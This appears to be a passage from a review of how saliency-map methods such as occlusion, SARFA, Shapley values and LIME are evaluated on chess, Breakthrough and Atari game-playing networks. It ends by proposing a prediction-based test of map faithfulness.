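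The test's design also partly explains the poor results for the other two classes. Many of the marked squares are empty, and occlusion always gives an empty square a score of 0. In a check position, the answer includes the checking piece only if it can be captured. Removing that piece would usually end the check, so occlusion can highlight it even when the answer leaves it out, which counts as an error.

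In the mate test, the network usually classified the altered positions correctly. This is some reassurance that it can handle positions unlike those it was trained on, although recognising mate is much easier than evaluating a middlegame. Like single removals, the answers also miss pieces that duplicate each other's role. If two pieces guard the same escape square, removing either one leaves the king in mate, so the answer includes neither.

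In one example, a black queen on h5 mates a white king on h3. Black's pawn on f4 guards g3 and White's own pawn on g2 blocks another exit, so the mate depends on both pawns. Four other methods, based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, clearly highlighted the king and queen but gave the pawns little weight.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the distance measure. By Euclidean distance, where lower is better, occlusion scores 10.22 for mate, far worse than the 2.78 of a gradient method called Integrated Gradients. But a map with large numbers can have a high Euclidean distance even if its pattern is right. Suppose the correct answer for four squares is 1, 1, 0, 0. A map with the values 7, 7, 0, 0 correlates perfectly with that answer but has a distance of 8.5, while one with the values 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 has no correlation but a distance of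 only 1.2. Correlation is the better guide for a coloured board because a reader sees only which squares are brighter than others.

These tests compare the maps with the rules of chess, so they don't directly measure faithfulness or agreement with people. A close match suggests that the network uses the right pieces and that the method finds them. If the match is poor, the problem could be in the network or the method.

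### Deleting pieces in Breakthrough

The Breakthrough experiment by Pálsson and his supervisor, Yngvi Björnsson, used a board of five columns and six rows. They tested single removal, Shapley values, LIME and four methods that use the network's internal calculations. They left out SARFA because they wanted to explain the network's evaluation rather than its choice of move.

The table gives the full results of deleting each method's highest- or lowest-ranked piece from level positions and playing out the games. When no piece was deleted, the player to move won 51% of the games.

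| Method | Wins without the highest-ranked piece | Wins without the lowest-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% |
| GradientShap | 36% | 54% |
| Shapley values | 38% | 58% |
| Integrated Gradients | 38% | 43% |
| Gradient times input | 49% | 52% |

Gradient times input was the weakest at finding an important piece, since deleting the piece it ranked highest had little effect. Single removal was the strongest, but the test favours that method because it ranks highest the piece whose deletion most lowers the network's evaluation, and the test then deletes that piece. Still, the result shows that when deleting a piece greatly lowers the evaluation, the player also wins less often.

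Single removal did much worse in a second test. The researchers took positions where the player to move was a slight favourite and deleted that player's pieces one by one, starting with those ranked least important. A good ranking should keep the win rate high for as long as possible. LIME and Shapley values did best, and single removal was among the worst, probably because it underrates pieces that can replace each other, so both were deleted early.

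A third test, which didn't alter the board, measured how each method scored the piece that was about to win the game by reaching the far side, two moves by each player before it got there. LIME and Shapley values usually gave this piece a high score, while single removal gave it a lower score than any other method did. A low score isn't necessarily a mistake, because another piece might have won just as easily, but a student would want the map to highlight the winning piece.

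Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict the scores from simple facts about each piece. How far a piece had advanced was easily the best predictor. For Shapley values, its average influence was 1.44, compared with 0.29 for the next best predictor. A map that coloured the most advanced pieces might therefore look much like a Shapley map. They didn't test such a map, so we can't tell how much better the real methods are.

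These experiments come closer to testing faithfulness than the expert labels do, because the correct answer comes from how the program plays. But they cover only evaluations, in a game with one kind of piece.

### Random weights and hidden screens in Atari

Huber and colleagues tested five methods on programs that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout: occlusion, the policy score of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME and RISE, which hides many random parts of the screen at once. Their version of occlusion measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, which is essentially the score that Iyer and colleagues use, though they didn't include that method by name.

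The first test replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones. The policy score did poorly, while most of the other methods passed. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong things.

The second test measured whether the highlighted parts of the screen are enough to restore the program's output. It started with the whole screen hidden and uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is faithful, the output should recover quickly. The researchers uncovered pixels instead of hiding the important ones first because hiding is too similar to how the maps are made, which is a problem in the Breakthrough experiments.

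They separately measured the chosen action's Q-value, which largely reflects how well the game is going, and its *advantage*, the amount by which that Q-value exceeds the average over all actions. With black patches and a black starting screen, SARFA did best on advantage in three of the four games, but occlusion did much better than SARFA on Q-values in all four.

This supports SARFA's main claim, that explaining a move requires a different score from explaining an evaluation. In Pac-Man, for example, the other methods often highlighted the on-screen points total, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined did. The total shows how well the game is going but doesn't help the program decide where to turn, much as White's queen raises the evaluation without explaining the bishop move to b6.

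The results also depended heavily on how the researchers hid the screen. These are the advantage scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | Starting from a black screen | Starting from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA with black patches | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred patches | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The same formula can produce maps that do much better than a random map or worse than one, depending on whether the test hides things the way they were hidden to make the map. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows only how sensitive the program is to one type of change. A chess map made by removing pieces may likewise do well when the test removes pieces and badly when it moves them.

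The 2022 journal version of this study prints SARFA's relevance term correctly, so the error in the earlier appendix probably didn't affect these results.

### Recent work on chess networks

No one appears to have published a similar test of SARFA or Shapley maps on a strong chess network. Spinnato gives only worked examples. Other recent studies test explanations of Leela's internal calculations rather than maps. Lin and colleagues check theirs by intervening in the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats an experiment that switches off a single connection between two squares and measures the effect on the odds of the correct move. Such interventions give more direct evidence of what a network uses than any comparison with experts. Researchers could also use them to check maps, by testing whether the squares that matter inside the network hold the pieces that the maps score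 highly.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from Razlighi and colleagues' chess-playing image and video generators. Attention was little help in the image model, but it agreed with piece removal in the video model. In puzzles where the player can win an enemy piece, that piece received 1.13 times the attention expected by chance, and removing it lowered the strength of the move's mark by 0.61. For other enemy pieces, the figures were 0.86 and 0.02. Where the two methods disagreed, they trusted removal because it tests a piece's effect directly. They used removal to judge the attention maps, so their experiment doesn't test removal itself.

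Their altered boards do show how much a network's response to a missing or shifted piece can vary. The table compares two models that each solved 40.9% of ordinary puzzles after training on the same million examples. One generates images and has an extra step that steers it away from losing moves, and the other is a language model that reads the position as FEN.

| When a changed piece makes another move clearly best | Image model | Language model |
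|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old move | 49.8% | 65.6% |
| Finds the new best move | 29.5% | 18.2% |

The models do equally well on puzzles, but the language model is more likely to keep playing the old move after the reason for it is gone. A removal map of that model would often leave a crucial piece uncoloured. The map would be faithful, because the piece did not affect the model's move, but it would be a poor guide to chess. Scoring the map against expert labels would penalize it for the model's mistake.

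### A test that would settle more

A better test would use a map to predict what the engine will do on boards that were not used to make it. A researcher could make the map by removing single pieces, use it to predict which other changes will alter the engine's move, and then run the engine to check. These changes could include removing two pieces at once, moving a piece to a neighbouring square, or putting a pawn on an open line. Removing single pieces again would prove little, because the map already contains those results.

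Suppose the engine, playing White, can't mate on g7 because either of two black knights can prevent it, so it chooses another move. If both knights are removed, the engine will switch to the mate. A map of single removals scores each knight near 0, because the other still prevents the mate, wrongly suggesting that the engine would keep its move without both knights. Shapley values calculated for the chosen move would give both knights credit, and so would indicate the switch.

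The test would take under a minute for a position with 30 removable pieces, which has 435 pairs, if the engine spent a tenth of a second on each. The researcher would have to leave out illegal positions and those where the original move is no longer possible, since the engine has to change its move there regardless of what led to the original choice.

The predictions should come from a fixed rule, such as adding the scores of the two missing pieces, so that a failed prediction can't be due to someone misreading the map. Huber and colleagues describe an Atari study in which researchers tested hypotheses they had formed by looking at maps. When a hypothesis failed, no one could be sure whether the map was wrong or the researchers had misread it.

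The map should also predict the engine's behaviour better than simpler rankings do, such as ranking pieces by their usual values or by their distance from the squares of the chosen move. If those rankings predict it equally well, the map has revealed nothing particular about the engine. The researcher should also run the engine several times on the original board, because its move may vary between runs, and this variation could be mistaken for an effect of removing a piece or masking a square.

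A long search by a stronger engine could then check whether the best move changed on each altered board, as Stockfish did for Razlighi and colleagues. This would separate the map's errors from the engine's. If the map predicts a change and the engine keeps its move, the map is unfaithful. If the map correctly predicts that the engine will keep its move, but the stronger engine's search shows that the best move changed, the map is faithful and the engine is wrong.

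The same design would improve on the puzzle study. One group of players could see a position, the engine's move and a map, then predict whether the engine would still play that move on an altered board. Another group would make the same predictions without a map. Both groups would know the engine's move, so the map could no longer help just by showing which piece to move.
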